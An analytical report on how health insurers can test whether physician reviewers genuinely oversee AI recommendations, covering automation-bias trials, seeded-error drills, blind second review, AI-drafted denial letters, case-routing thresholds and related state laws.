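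Training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from automation bias, though the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Prompts at the moment of decision look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and the same number of planted errors. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These physicians may have deferred more wisely by relying on the other models' ratings, which is good for accuracy but isn't quite independent judgment.

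The evidence on time pressure is indirect. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and Spitzer's radiologists had no upper limit, so haste can't be the only reason people follow wrong advice. Neither study compared a short limit with a long one.

Asking reviewers how much the software influenced them isn't a substitute for testing, though it would be cheap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students rated the software's influence on their diagnoses. Both those whose accuracy had improved and those whose accuracy had worsened rated it higher than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. The students apparently noticed that the software had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

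### Green's objection to human oversight

If people often miss errors, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making bad software look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and argued that most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to the human in charge and leave that person to take the blame.

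Green writes mainly about governments but says that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and it fits health insurance closely. An insurer can tell its members that physicians make the decisions, and a regulator can tell the public that the law requires this. If a denial turns out to be wrong, the medical director's name is on it, even though no one has to show that she could have caught the error.

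The Los Angeles study, which is newer and can be read as less bleak, supports well-designed review. Its students had more than twice the time that court staff have, and they had the evidence on screen. The study offers little support for an insurer whose physicians read a summary and sign.

Some errors are also easier to catch than the ones that worry Green. Many of his examples are predictions about people, such as pretrial risk scores, and a judge can't look up what a defendant will do next year. A medical director who wants to know whether a patient fell on day 11 can look it up. This argument seems right for factual errors and omissions but is less convincing for forecasts such as nH Predict's.

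The most practical reply is that patients would be worse off without the rules, since insurers could then deny care with no clinician involved. Green doesn't propose simply removing the rules. He wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without public approval. That approval has no obvious equivalent for a private insurer, but the first part of the proposal applies easily. An insurer should test whether its physicians catch the software's mistakes before it counts them as a safeguard.

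### Why the agreement rate misleads

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human's final decision matches the AI's recommendation. It is the easiest figure to get, because an insurer that stores both can calculate it in seconds, but it provides very little evidence about whether reviewers decide independently.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, 80 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them without overturning a correct one. The reviewer who catches 60 of the errors agrees with the software 94% of the time, and the one who catches only 20 agrees 98% of the time. These rates look almost the same, but the first reviewer wrongly denies care to 20 people and the second to 60.

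| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct ones overturned | Agreement rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 of 80 | 0 | 94% | 75% |
| Inattentive | 20 of 80 | 0 | 98% | 25% |
| Overturns 60 cases at random | About 5 of 80 | About 55 | 94% | About 6% |
| Perfect, with better software | 20 of 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% |

The last two rows show why the agreement rate alone can't distinguish careful review from inattentive review. A reviewer who overturned 60 recommendations at random would have the same agreement rate as the careful reviewer. If the vendor improved the software so that only 20 recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would have the same rate as the inattentive one. A regulator who set a maximum agreement rate would penalize the use of accurate software and encourage physicians to overturn a few cases just to lower their rate.

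*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same point about research, that agreement doesn't show whether people were right or how the advice influenced them. The agreement rate can still be a reason to look closer. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might legally count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An agreement rate of 99.9% over thousands of difficult cases would be good reason to run one of the tests below.

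### Two better measures

The share of wrong recommendations caught is the number of wrong recommendations the reviewer overturned divided by the total number of wrong recommendations. In the example, it is 75% for the careful reviewer and 25% for the inattentive one. It needs to be read alongside the share of correct recommendations overturned, because a physician who rejected everything would catch every error. Calculating these shares requires establishing which recommendations were wrong, and the insurer's ordinary records don't contain that information.

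The other measure is how often reviewers change their first view to match the recommendation. Suppose a medical director records a first view in 200 cases before she sees what the software recommends. She disagrees with the software in 40 of them, and in 30 of those 40 her final decision matches the recommendation. She switched to the recommendation in 15% of all cases, but in 75% of the cases where she first disagreed. The second figure is more informative, because the first is lower the more often she and the software agree from the start.

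Physicians are sometimes right to switch to the software's answer. The dermatology study contains 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the software's was right, but not both. Physicians switched in 127 of these (58%): 110 of the 171 in which the software was right and 17 of the 48 in which it was wrong. Ideally, they would have switched in all of the first group and none of the second. An insurer can separate these two groups only if someone later determines who was right, but it can calculate the overall rate from its own records and track it over time.

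Reviewers could defeat the measure by writing "unsure" every time, since a reviewer who records no view can't be shown to have changed it. But honest uncertainty is also common in difficult cases. It makes sense to count "unsure" answers separately, and to be suspicious of a physician who is unsure about nearly everything and then always agrees with the software.

### What review time can show

Review time is most useful when compared with the minimum time needed to read the essential notes in a file. If those notes run to 1,200 words, a person who reads 400 words a minute needs three minutes. A physician who opened the file for the first time and signed after 40 seconds didn't read them all, and the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for Cigna's denials would be too short to read a single paragraph. An insurer could calculate the minimum for each case from the length of the key documents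 and flag every denial signed in less time.

Review time is much weaker evidence once it exceeds the floor. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians spent about nine minutes on each written case. Worledge's research assistants took 14 minutes to apply their checklist to a court file. The court's own attorneys have four minutes for about 55 pages, or just over four seconds per page. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests on the grounds that the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

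A longer review is not necessarily a better one. The students who used software were both faster and more accurate than those who worked alone, and a medical director who knows where to look may need less time than a new colleague. If an insurer turned the minimum review time into a target, physicians would probably just leave files open for longer.

Even this limited information is missing for insurers. Stanford researchers told Becker's Payer Issues that the most relevant figure is how long people spend on files they deny, and that insurers haven't shared it. An average over all requests would hide that figure, because quick approvals would lower the average.

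### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another physician decides the same case without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer should work from the original documents as they stood at the time of the first decision, because a summary by the same software would repeat the software's omissions. The insurer should draw the cases at random from all recommended denials, including those the first reviewer overturned, and mix in some recommended approvals so that the second reviewer can't guess what the software recommended.

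Physicians sometimes disagree even without software, so a disagreement between the two reviewers doesn't prove that the software influenced the first. To measure how often physicians disagree, the insurer needs a third review, also blind. Suppose two blind reviewers disagree in 12% of cases, but a blind reviewer disagrees with the original decision in 20%. If most of the extra disagreements are denials that the blind reviewers would have approved, the software's recommendations probably made the first reviewers more likely to deny. Heavier workloads could have the same effect, so the blind reviewers should work under similar conditions.

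Worledge's team similarly audited 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment. Three research assistants read each case independently, and the majority view counted as correct. By that standard, 4% of the judgments should never have been granted, 10% should have been for less money, and 32% needed corrected papers first.

Even with a detailed checklist, the assistants didn't always agree. On five of the seven requirements, their agreement ranged from 88% to 97%, but they would often have agreed by chance because most files met most requirements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. The questions were mostly factual, such as whether an address matched, so agreement on medical necessity may well be lower.

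Giving each of 200 cases two blind reviews would take about 94 hours at 14 minutes per review, which is feasible for a large insurer. A serious weakness of the method is that reviewers who all work for the same insurer, with the same criteria and the same pressure to save money, can agree and all be wrong, so some should come from outside. When the blind reviewers would have approved care that the insurer denied, the insurer should reopen the case as well as record the disagreement.

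### Changing the recommendation

An insurer can measure how much its physician reviewers rely on the software even when they can't agree on the right answer. It can take closed cases, show half of the reviewers a recommendation to deny and the other half a recommendation to approve, and keep everything else the same. This design is close to that of the trial in Pakistan, except that nobody has to decide which recommendation is wrong.

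Suppose 30 reviewers each decide the same 20 difficult cases. For each case, the software recommends denial to 15 reviewers and approval to the other 15, which gives 300 decisions under each recommendation. If reviewers deny 65% of requests when the software recommends denial and 45% when it recommends approval, the recommendation determined the outcome in at least a fifth of the decisions. If the two figures are nearly equal, the recommendation made little difference overall.

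Some influence is reasonable in close cases, as it would be from a trusted colleague. A 20-point gap would be much more worrying when the file clearly supports one answer.

### Seeded errors

A seeded-error test places recommendations known to be wrong among ordinary-looking cases to see how many the reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes how an organisation might do this and compares it to the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists a similar idea, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for companies to consider.

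The insurer could test reviewers with a closed case in which the woman with the broken hip clearly needed the stay. It would remove the fall from the software's summary, leave it in the therapy notes and recommend a denial. A reviewer passes by finding the fall and approving the stay, or at least asking for more information. Before the test, three physicians should each read the full file and independently agree that the denial would be wrong. The insurer has to drop any case on which they disagree, so a good result shows only that reviewers catch clear errors.

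A perfect score is stronger evidence when the insurer plants more errors. A reviewer who missed 5% of such errors would have a 95% chance of catching each one, and a 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, chance of catching 59 in a row. So if she catches all 59, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 5%. With 58 errors the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% cutoff for that claim.

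| Planted errors, none missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the reviewer misses one planted error, the insurer needs 93 in total to support the same 5% claim. It must also fix the number in advance so that it can't keep testing until the result looks good.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and resemble the ones that the software makes. If all 59 errors were missing falls, the test would show only that reviewers find missing falls. If the insurer spread the 59 errors over ten medical directors, the test would provide some evidence about the group, but each director would see only about six errors, so one who misses a third of them could go undetected.

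Reviewers can miss errors for reasons unrelated to the software. A tired physician, for example, might overlook the fall with or without a recommendation. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. To test for it, the insurer can give the same files to other reviewers without a recommendation. If these reviewers find 90% of the planted problems and those who see recommendations find 60%, the software is making review worse. If both groups find 60%, the misses have another cause, and hiding the recommendation won't prevent them.

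Reviewers who know that they are being tested will read more carefully. Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and risk: unannounced drills during normal work give the most accurate picture, and a separate test environment is safest. An insurer could tell its staff that tests happen throughout the year without saying when. If planted errors made up 2% of the files of a medical director who handles 30 cases a day, she would see all 59 in about five months and spend roughly ten hours on them, at ten minutes each. When reviewers know about a test, a bad result is still strong evidence against the process, because they presumably did worse on ordinary days, but a good result is much weaker evidence in its favor.

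Planted errors must never affect a real member. The insurer should use closed cases under invented names, and block them from producing a letter, a payment or a change to anyone's coverage. Changing a recommendation in a live case would be indefensible, even if somebody planned to correct it before the notice went out, because a patient waiting to leave hospital could wait an extra day because of the test. Closed cases still contain real health information, so removing the name isn't enough to protect the patient's privacy if the details are unusual.

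The tests can also change how physicians work. Hunter and colleagues warn that some people may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice, and that constant suspicion could hurt morale. They suggest debriefing people after each drill and starting with a simple warning when someone fails. An insurer should also plant some recommendations that are correct but look doubtful, to check whether its physicians have begun overturning correct recommendations.

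## Letters and messages drafted by software

If software writes the letter, a member can get a false explanation of a decision that a medical director made carefully. In July, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Even if he is right, members can't tell from his statement who wrote the reasons in their letters.

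Insurers send at least three kinds of text to members, and each needs a different check.

| Text | What it does | What a person needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Denial notice | Refuses or ends coverage, and starts the time limit for an appeal | Whether the reasons are the reviewer's own, and whether every fact, criterion and "missing" document matches the file |
| Explanation of benefits or of appeal rights | Sets out what the insurer paid, what the member owes or how to appeal | Amounts, deadlines and addresses |
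| Reply to a member's question | Usually has no legal effect, though she may act on it | Whether it answers her question and is true of her plan, and whether her message was really an appeal |

An explanation of benefits or appeal rights needs exact figures, though it doesn't need a clinician's review. Under the federal claims rule in the eCFR, members of employer health plans have at least 180 days to appeal a denial. The same rule gives 60 days as the general minimum for benefit plans, so somebody who half remembers the rule could miss a wrong number in a draft. For this kind of text, a fixed template that a lawyer has approved once seems safer than a new draft for every member.

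When software drafts an ordinary reply, the risk is that it misinterprets what the member wants. A member who writes, "Why did you stop my treatment? I can't wait," may be requesting an expedited appeal, and a polite explanation may be the wrong response. The federal rule lets members request expedited appeals orally or in writing in urgent cases.

### What a denial notice must contain

The federal rule covers employer plans, both insured and self-insured. A denial notice from a health plan must include, in language the member can understand:

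- the specific reason or reasons for the denial;
- the plan provisions behind it;
- any further material the member needs to supply, and why;
- how to appeal, the time limits, and her right to sue if the appeal fails;
- any internal guideline or similar criterion that the plan relied on, or an offer of a free copy;
- for a denial on medical grounds, an explanation of the clinical judgment as applied to her own circumstances, or an offer to provide one free on request.

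In urgent cases, the notice must also describe the faster appeal process. The plan may give the information orally first but must follow up in writing within three days.

The offers of a free copy or explanation weaken the notice as evidence, because a plan can comply without putting any clinical reasoning in the letter. If the member then asks for the reasoning, someone may write it weeks after the decision. The rule is stricter for disability benefits, where the notice must explain why the plan disagreed with the professionals who treated the claimant. Health plans don't have to explain this in their first denial notice, although it would be useful there because generic text can't explain a disagreement about a particular patient.

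Medicare Advantage plans follow separate notice rules, which also require specific reasons and an explanation of appeal rights.

Since June 2026, the Washington Legislature has also required insurers that deny a prior authorization request to give the credentials, board certifications and specialties of "the provider who had clinical oversight over the determination". A surgeon can then object if, for example, a dermatologist oversaw the denial of a hip operation.

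The disclosure of a physician's credentials doesn't show who wrote the letter. The law requires the credentials of the physician who oversaw the determination, but doesn't require that physician to read the notice. A member could therefore see "board-certified in orthopaedic surgery" next to reasons that no orthopaedic surgeon has seen. Readers will naturally assume that the physician wrote or approved the explanation, so the disclosure is slightly misleading when software has drafted the text.

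Washington's definition of AI includes content generation, so a tool that drafts letters counts as AI, but the state's rules for AI in prior authorization may not have much effect on it. Several of them govern what the AI bases "its determination" on, and a drafting tool doesn't make determinations. The duty to review the AI's performance periodically more plausibly applies if writing a denial letter is a "prior authorization function", a phrase the act doesn't define.

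### How a draft can supply a reason nobody held

Suppose a medical director denies a request by choosing "clinical information does not support the service" from a menu, and the insurer uses a language model to write the notice. The menu entry is too vague for the federal rule, so the model searches the request and the criteria for a more specific reason. It finds a criterion that appears unmet and writes a clear paragraph about it.

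The drafted paragraph may be plausible and even medically sound, but the rule requires the reason for this denial, and the medical director may have had a different one. If her only reason was the recommendation on her screen, the member can't tell that from the letter either. A notice that only repeated the menu entry would at least have been obviously uninformative, and the member could have complained about it.

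Requiring specific reasons makes this more likely, but members need the detail to appeal, so notices should stay specific. As with the decision record, the reviewer can write her reasons before she sees a draft, so that the software only rephrases them.

A person who checks the draft may not catch the substitution. The review *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that generative models increase automation bias, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. The studies it found had not tested this directly. Also, a checker who didn't make the decision can compare the draft with the file but not with the medical director's thinking.

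### What clinicians do with drafted messages

The research on editing comes from doctors and clinics that use software to draft replies to patients. None of the studies below involved an insurer.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each surgeon wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts for others, and told the software how to change its drafts for the rest. The surgeons left 110 of 144 drafts (76%) unchanged when they could edit the text directly, and 93 (65%) when they had to give instructions instead.

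Other surgeons in the study rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had written them. They judged answers that began as software drafts to be more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. Many drafts probably needed no changes.

The timings also suggest that the surgeons read what they approved. They spent 28 seconds on the average draft and 50 seconds on those they edited, which leaves about 21 seconds for each draft they didn't change. That was enough time to read a draft of roughly 60 words. But editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer (52 seconds), so the time saved came from the drafts they didn't change. An insurer that expects drafting software to save staff time therefore depends on staff not editing much.

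The most worrying finding, from the interviews, concerns a draft that advised patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but he left the sentence in because it was "not completely wrong". In such a case, the patient gets the software's advice under the surgeon's name. A medical director could easily do the same with a denial letter whose stated reason is acceptable but isn't her own.

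In everyday practice, clinicians appear to use far fewer drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined activity logs from 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians used few drafts in live trials and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

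These results are compatible with the Indian study. The surgeons answered general questions that have standard answers, while real patients ask about their own symptoms and medicines. Clinicians using the software in practice could also ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, so the drafts they used were probably the better ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own.

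*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two ways drafting can fail. Some drafts need so much editing that they add work, and some poor drafts reach the patient unedited. An insurer will notice the first problem quickly because its own staff lose time. It may never hear about the second, in which the member loses time or an appeal.

Neither the surgeons' results nor the New York logs show what share of wrong drafts clinicians miss, because nobody planted errors to count. An insurer could measure this for its own letters with a seeded-error test, in which it adds false sentences to drafts for closed cases and counts how many its reviewers miss.

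The percentages don't carry over to insurers. A doctor who replies to a patient often knows her and will hear from her if the answer is wrong, while a medical director has usually never met the member. A clinic's reply also rarely starts a legal deadline. The temptation to leave an acceptable sentence alone probably does carry over, since it depends mainly on how much effort an edit takes.

A second model can check the first one's drafts, but not reliably enough to replace a person. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built such a checker at Stanford and compared it with a physician on 100 drafts. The physician found at least one error in 57 drafts, though the usual error rate may be lower because the researchers deliberately included many drafts that the checker had flagged. The checker identified exactly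 the same errors as the physician, or agreed that there were none, in 33 drafts. When it could also see how clinicians had answered similar messages, the number rose to 50.

Past examples might help less with a denial letter, which can closely resemble many earlier ones and still misstate what is in the member's file.

### Comparing the draft with the letter

A surgeon asks an insurer to approve a shoulder operation for a 46-year-old man with coverage through his employer. The insurer's criteria require that the patient has had at least six weeks of physical therapy and is no longer improving. The surgeon's office has faxed 44 pages, and the therapist's final report is on page 38. It shows eight weeks of therapy, with the shoulder still improving at the end.

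The medical director reads the report and denies the operation because therapy is still helping. The drafting software works from a summary that left out page 38. The table shows the software's draft and two ways an employee might edit it.

| Version | Explanation in the letter |
|---|---|
| Draft | "We cannot approve this surgery because we did not receive records of at least six weeks of physical therapy." |
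| Light edit | "Unfortunately, we are unable to approve your surgery at this time, as we have not received records of at least six weeks of physical therapy." |
| Correction | "Your therapist's report shows eight weeks of therapy, with your shoulder still improving at the end. We cover this surgery only when therapy no longer helps." |

If the insurer sends the draft unchanged, the man will ask for records the insurer already has. He may then wait weeks for a second denial that gives the real reason. The notice would probably also break the federal rule, both by giving the wrong reason and by asking for material the insurer doesn't need.

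An examiner who compares the draft with the sent letter and the file can prove that the letter was false and that nobody corrected it. She can't conclude from this that the medical director ignored the therapy report, which the director had read before the mistake occurred. If the insurer had kept only the letter, the examiner might well have blamed the wrong person.

The light edit proves that somebody worked on the text, but not that they checked it, and they clearly didn't check the one statement that mattered. A count of changed words would still record this as human involvement. Researchers often use a similar count, called edit distance, to measure how much clinicians change drafts. It is a rough measure of effort, but a small change can matter more than a large one. In Sharma's study, one draft said that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon changed only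 a few words to make the answer yes. Many of the other edits only removed unnecessary detail.

The correction is much better evidence, because whoever made it must have known about the therapy report before the letter went out, unless the software also suggested the new wording. The insurer should therefore record who made each change and when. If the medical director made the correction, it is hard to dispute that she knew about the report. But she might have found page 38 only while checking the letter, after denying the request.

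An error in a letter sometimes means the case should be reopened. If the medical director denied the surgery because she also believed the therapy records were missing, the reason for the denial no longer holds once an employee finds them. Rewriting the paragraph to support the same outcome would be worse than leaving the mistake in, because the member could no longer see that the decision was based on a mistake.

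A draft needs no edits if it matches both the file and the medical director's recorded reason, and an insurer that expected edits to every letter would only get more minor ones. It is most useful to compare the sent letter with the reason the medical director recorded before the software wrote anything. It doesn't matter much who chose the words if the two agree, but the insurer has to explain any difference, whether or not anyone edited the draft.

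### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in the January 2025 version reproduced by FindLaw, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

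The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require any record of it. If a patient complained that her doctor had sent an AI message without reading it, the clinic could produce a name and a timestamp, but these would prove only that the doctor pressed "send". A more convincing record would include the reviewer's licence and both the draft and the sent text. If the draft was correct and needed no edits, better evidence would be that the clinic's doctors usually catch errors planted in test drafts.

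The exemption also gives providers a reason to review messages as quickly as possible, since one click removes the disclaimer. Carolyn Metnick, a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, advises providers to strengthen their oversight so that review doesn't become a rubber stamp. An earlier version of the bill partly avoided this problem. It would have kept the disclaimer on reviewed messages and allowed it to mention the review, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Patients would still have known that AI wrote the text.

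Recipients are unlikely to realise that software drafted a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals recognised 73% of the messages written by GPT-3.5 but only 50% of those written by real doctors, which is no better than guessing. Messages from newer models may well be harder to spot.

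California's AB 3030 doesn't cover insurers, so it gives a member no right to know that AI drafted her denial letter. The federal notice rule does bind employer health plans and applies however a letter was written, but it doesn't require the plan to disclose how it produced the text. Copying AB 3030 for insurers would have a limited effect. Its definition of clinical information leaves out billing and other administrative matters, which would exclude most explanations of benefits. For denial notices, an insurer could claim the exemption whenever the medical director had also approved the letter.

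A newer California law, AB 1979, offers a more useful distinction, between being able to exercise judgment and exercising it. It became law on September 30, 2026, and also applies to providers, not insurers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. An earlier version would have required the professional to exercise that judgment and would have barred clinical decisions based solely on the software's output.

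The new duty doesn't cover communication that involves no professional judgment. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which addresses the July version of the bill, gives automated reminders and notices of updated health records as examples. An insurer could apply the same distinction to the messages it sends. Software could send a reminder about a missing form without a clinician's approval, provided someone has checked that the form is missing. The clinical reason for a denial should come from the person who made the decision.

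## Ranked and routed cases

Software often selects which cases reach a medical director, even when she judges them independently and explains her decisions accurately. It can also affect how long those cases wait, how much time she has for each one, and what score she sees beside the file.

### How a threshold changes the number of denials

The most detailed public account of routing concerns EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary. More than 100 insurers hire it to review requests for scans, cancer treatment, heart procedures and other specialist care. In October 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore's software scores requests on their chance of approval, using data that the doctor's office enters. The software can approve a request, but only a doctor can deny one. If the software finds problems, the request goes to nurses and doctors.

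Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the software, which some insiders called "the dial", to send more requests to reviewers. It could send only requests that scored below 75% if it wanted fewer denials, or everything below 95% if it wanted more.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Reviewers would deny 60 of the 150 that score below 75% and 35 of the 350 that score between 75% and 95%.

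| | Threshold at 75% | Threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 850 | 500 |
| Sent to reviewers | 150 | 500 |
| Denied | 60 | 95 |
| Denials as a share of reviewed requests | 40% | 19% |
| Denials as a share of all requests | 6% | 9.5% |

The higher threshold adds 35 denials, even though every reviewer applies the same standard. An examiner who looked only at the reviewers' denial rate would think they had become more lenient. The extra denials could still be correct. A former EviCore account executive said people can pick up grey areas that the software misses.

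More troubling, former employees said EviCore sometimes sent more requests to reviewers because it hadn't saved its clients enough money, and didn't always tell the clients. They said it also reversed the change when doctors or employers complained about denials. Nearly all of ProPublica's sources were anonymous. A Cigna spokesperson said EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork.

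The spokesperson added that the teams that develop the algorithms work separately from the reviewers to prevent conflicts of interest. This separation may protect reviewers from pressure, but the threshold still raises or lowers the number of denials, whether or not any reviewer knows about it.

### Does AI deny care?

UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say that AI never denies care. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a company that handles billing for providers, told TechTarget that this is technically true, but that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter isn't neutral, because her company's clients want fewer denials. But her point is hard to dispute, because a request can be denied if the software routes it to a reviewer but not if the software approves it.

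Whether routing makes patients worse off depends on the comparison. Insurers can argue that without software a person would have to review all 1,000 requests, so automatic approval only spares people the risk of a denial. A 95% threshold spares 500 of them. But it exposes 350 more people to that risk than a 75% threshold would.

The insurers' comparison also assumes that they would require prior authorization for the same services without the software. Mello and colleagues warn that AI could make it cheaper and easier to deny or delay care. An insurer that can approve most requests at almost no cost has less reason to limit how many services need approval.

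Routing may also affect whether doctors send requests at all. Sutter says doctors don't know what the software is looking for, so they must either spend time adding clinical detail or risk a delay. While EviCore reviewed heart scans for Vermont's Medicaid programme, requests fell by 38% in a little over a year. Cigna says such declines happen because doctors order fewer inappropriate services once they know the latest evidence. Doctors say the process discourages legitimate requests. A denial rate can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out patients whose doctors never sent a request.

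### What one insurer's tests found

Published evidence on triage by insurers is thin, and much of it comes from former employees and internal company documents rather than from studies.

In 2021 a committee at UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, considered a model that sorted requests into "auto approved" and "force pended" (set aside for staff to evaluate). According to the 2024 staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the model factored in how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money the company could save by approving a request without paying someone to review it. Those savings give an insurer a reason to approve more requests, and committee members did worry about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" for Medicare Advantage.

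In initial tests, requests were handled faster and more were denied. According to the minutes, the additional denials were due to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians still made the decisions. The technology improved their reviews if the company's explanation was right, but otherwise it led them to deny care they would have approved without it. The company did the validation itself, and the Senate staff did not report the size of the increase in their account.

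The model's use of past denial rates could also keep those rates high, because services that reviewers often deny go to reviewers more often, which produces more denials. EviCore's score could have a similar problem if it estimates the chance of approval, as the former employees described. Such a score would predict the company's own decision, so a patient who needs a scan could score low because the company has often refused such scans.

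In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that two new reports by the federal health department's inspector general closely matched the subcommittee's 2024 findings on denials. Denials are therefore still a problem, but a count of them doesn't show how much routing contributed.

### Which laws reach ranking

Many state rules apply only to the final denial. Georgia's and Utah's are among them, according to the National Law Review, so an insurer there could let software send a request for review, or leave it waiting, without breaking those rules. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica in 2024 that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standards. He was more concerned about contracts that reward EviCore for reducing payments, because the law requires objective reviews.

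Iowa and Washington have since passed laws that cover delay as well as denial, as California's already did.

| What the software does | Iowa | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a request | Allowed | Expressly allowed |
| Sends a request to a reviewer | Allowed as part of an "initial review" | Probably allowed, since algorithms may "process" requests |
| Puts a request last in the queue | Unclear: depends on what counts as a decision to "delay" | Unclear, and only if the software uses machine learning |
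| Changes an urgent request to a standard one | Not on its own, if the decision is on medical grounds | Probably counts as a delay, with the same limit |

Neither legislature defined "delay". In Washington, an insurer must decide a standard electronic request within three days, not counting holidays, and an urgent one within one day. If software puts a standard request last in the queue, that patient could wait almost three days longer than the patient at the front, and the insurer would still meet the deadline. The insurer would argue that a request decided on time hasn't been delayed. But missing the deadline breaks the law with or without AI, so the word "delay" would add very little if it covered only late decisions.

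Software can reasonably be said to "delay" care when it holds back a particular request on medical grounds, for example by treating it as less urgent than the doctor did. Counting every referral to a person as a delay would go too far, because all such requests take longer than an automatic approval and both legislatures allow software to do the first sorting. The example of urgency is easier to settle in Iowa, where the General Assembly counts a change from urgent to standard as a "downgrade". From January 2027 a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make that decision, but neither has to approve a delay that involves no downgrade.

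The scope of Washington's rule also depends on the type of software. A 2025 bill in the Washington State Legislature would have stopped any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or related software tool" from being the sole means of delaying care. The enacted sentence names only artificial intelligence, which the act defines by reference to machine learning. A fixed rule that put every second request for a scan at the back of the queue might therefore be lawful, although it couldn't deny the scan without human review.

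Washington's requirement to report the share of denials "aided by AI" raises a similar problem. An insurer that uses AI to sort every request will report 100% if routing counts as aid, but could report zero if it doesn't. Neither figure would be much use unless regulators specify what counts as aid.

NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) records a December 2025 meeting where insurance regulators discussed a draft questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. A life insurers' trade group asked to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. The regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions. But they also agreed to treat models that "augment or automate" decisions about consumers as having direct consumer impact, which leaves out models that only "support" decisions. A company might classify software that orders a queue as support.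 The model would still be in the inventory, but the regulator might not ask about it again.

### Checking the cases that nobody reviewed

When human reviewers see only routed cases, the insurer can't tell how they would have decided the others. It may have approved requests that a physician would have refused, or routed some patients' requests to a reviewer while approving others that were no different.

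Sutter wants insurers to publish denial rates and waiting times separately for routed requests and the rest. The waiting times would be informative, but the denial rates would be little help in judging the software, because automatically approved requests have a denial rate of zero by design.

To supply the missing comparison, the insurer could randomly select 200 automatically approved requests each month and mix them with routed ones, so that reviewers can't tell which are which. The approvals would stand whatever the reviewers concluded, and no patient would wait for the result. At ten minutes per file, reviewing the 200 requests would take about 33 hours a month. If reviewers would have approved all 200, the insurer could say with 95% confidence that they would deny fewer than 1.5% of its automatic approvals.

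Cases close to the threshold are the most useful. Suppose reviewers would have denied 9% of requests that scored just above it and actually deny 10% of those just below. Reviewers judge the two groups almost the same, but only patients in the second group can be denied care. If the figures were 1% and 25%, the threshold would be much easier to defend.

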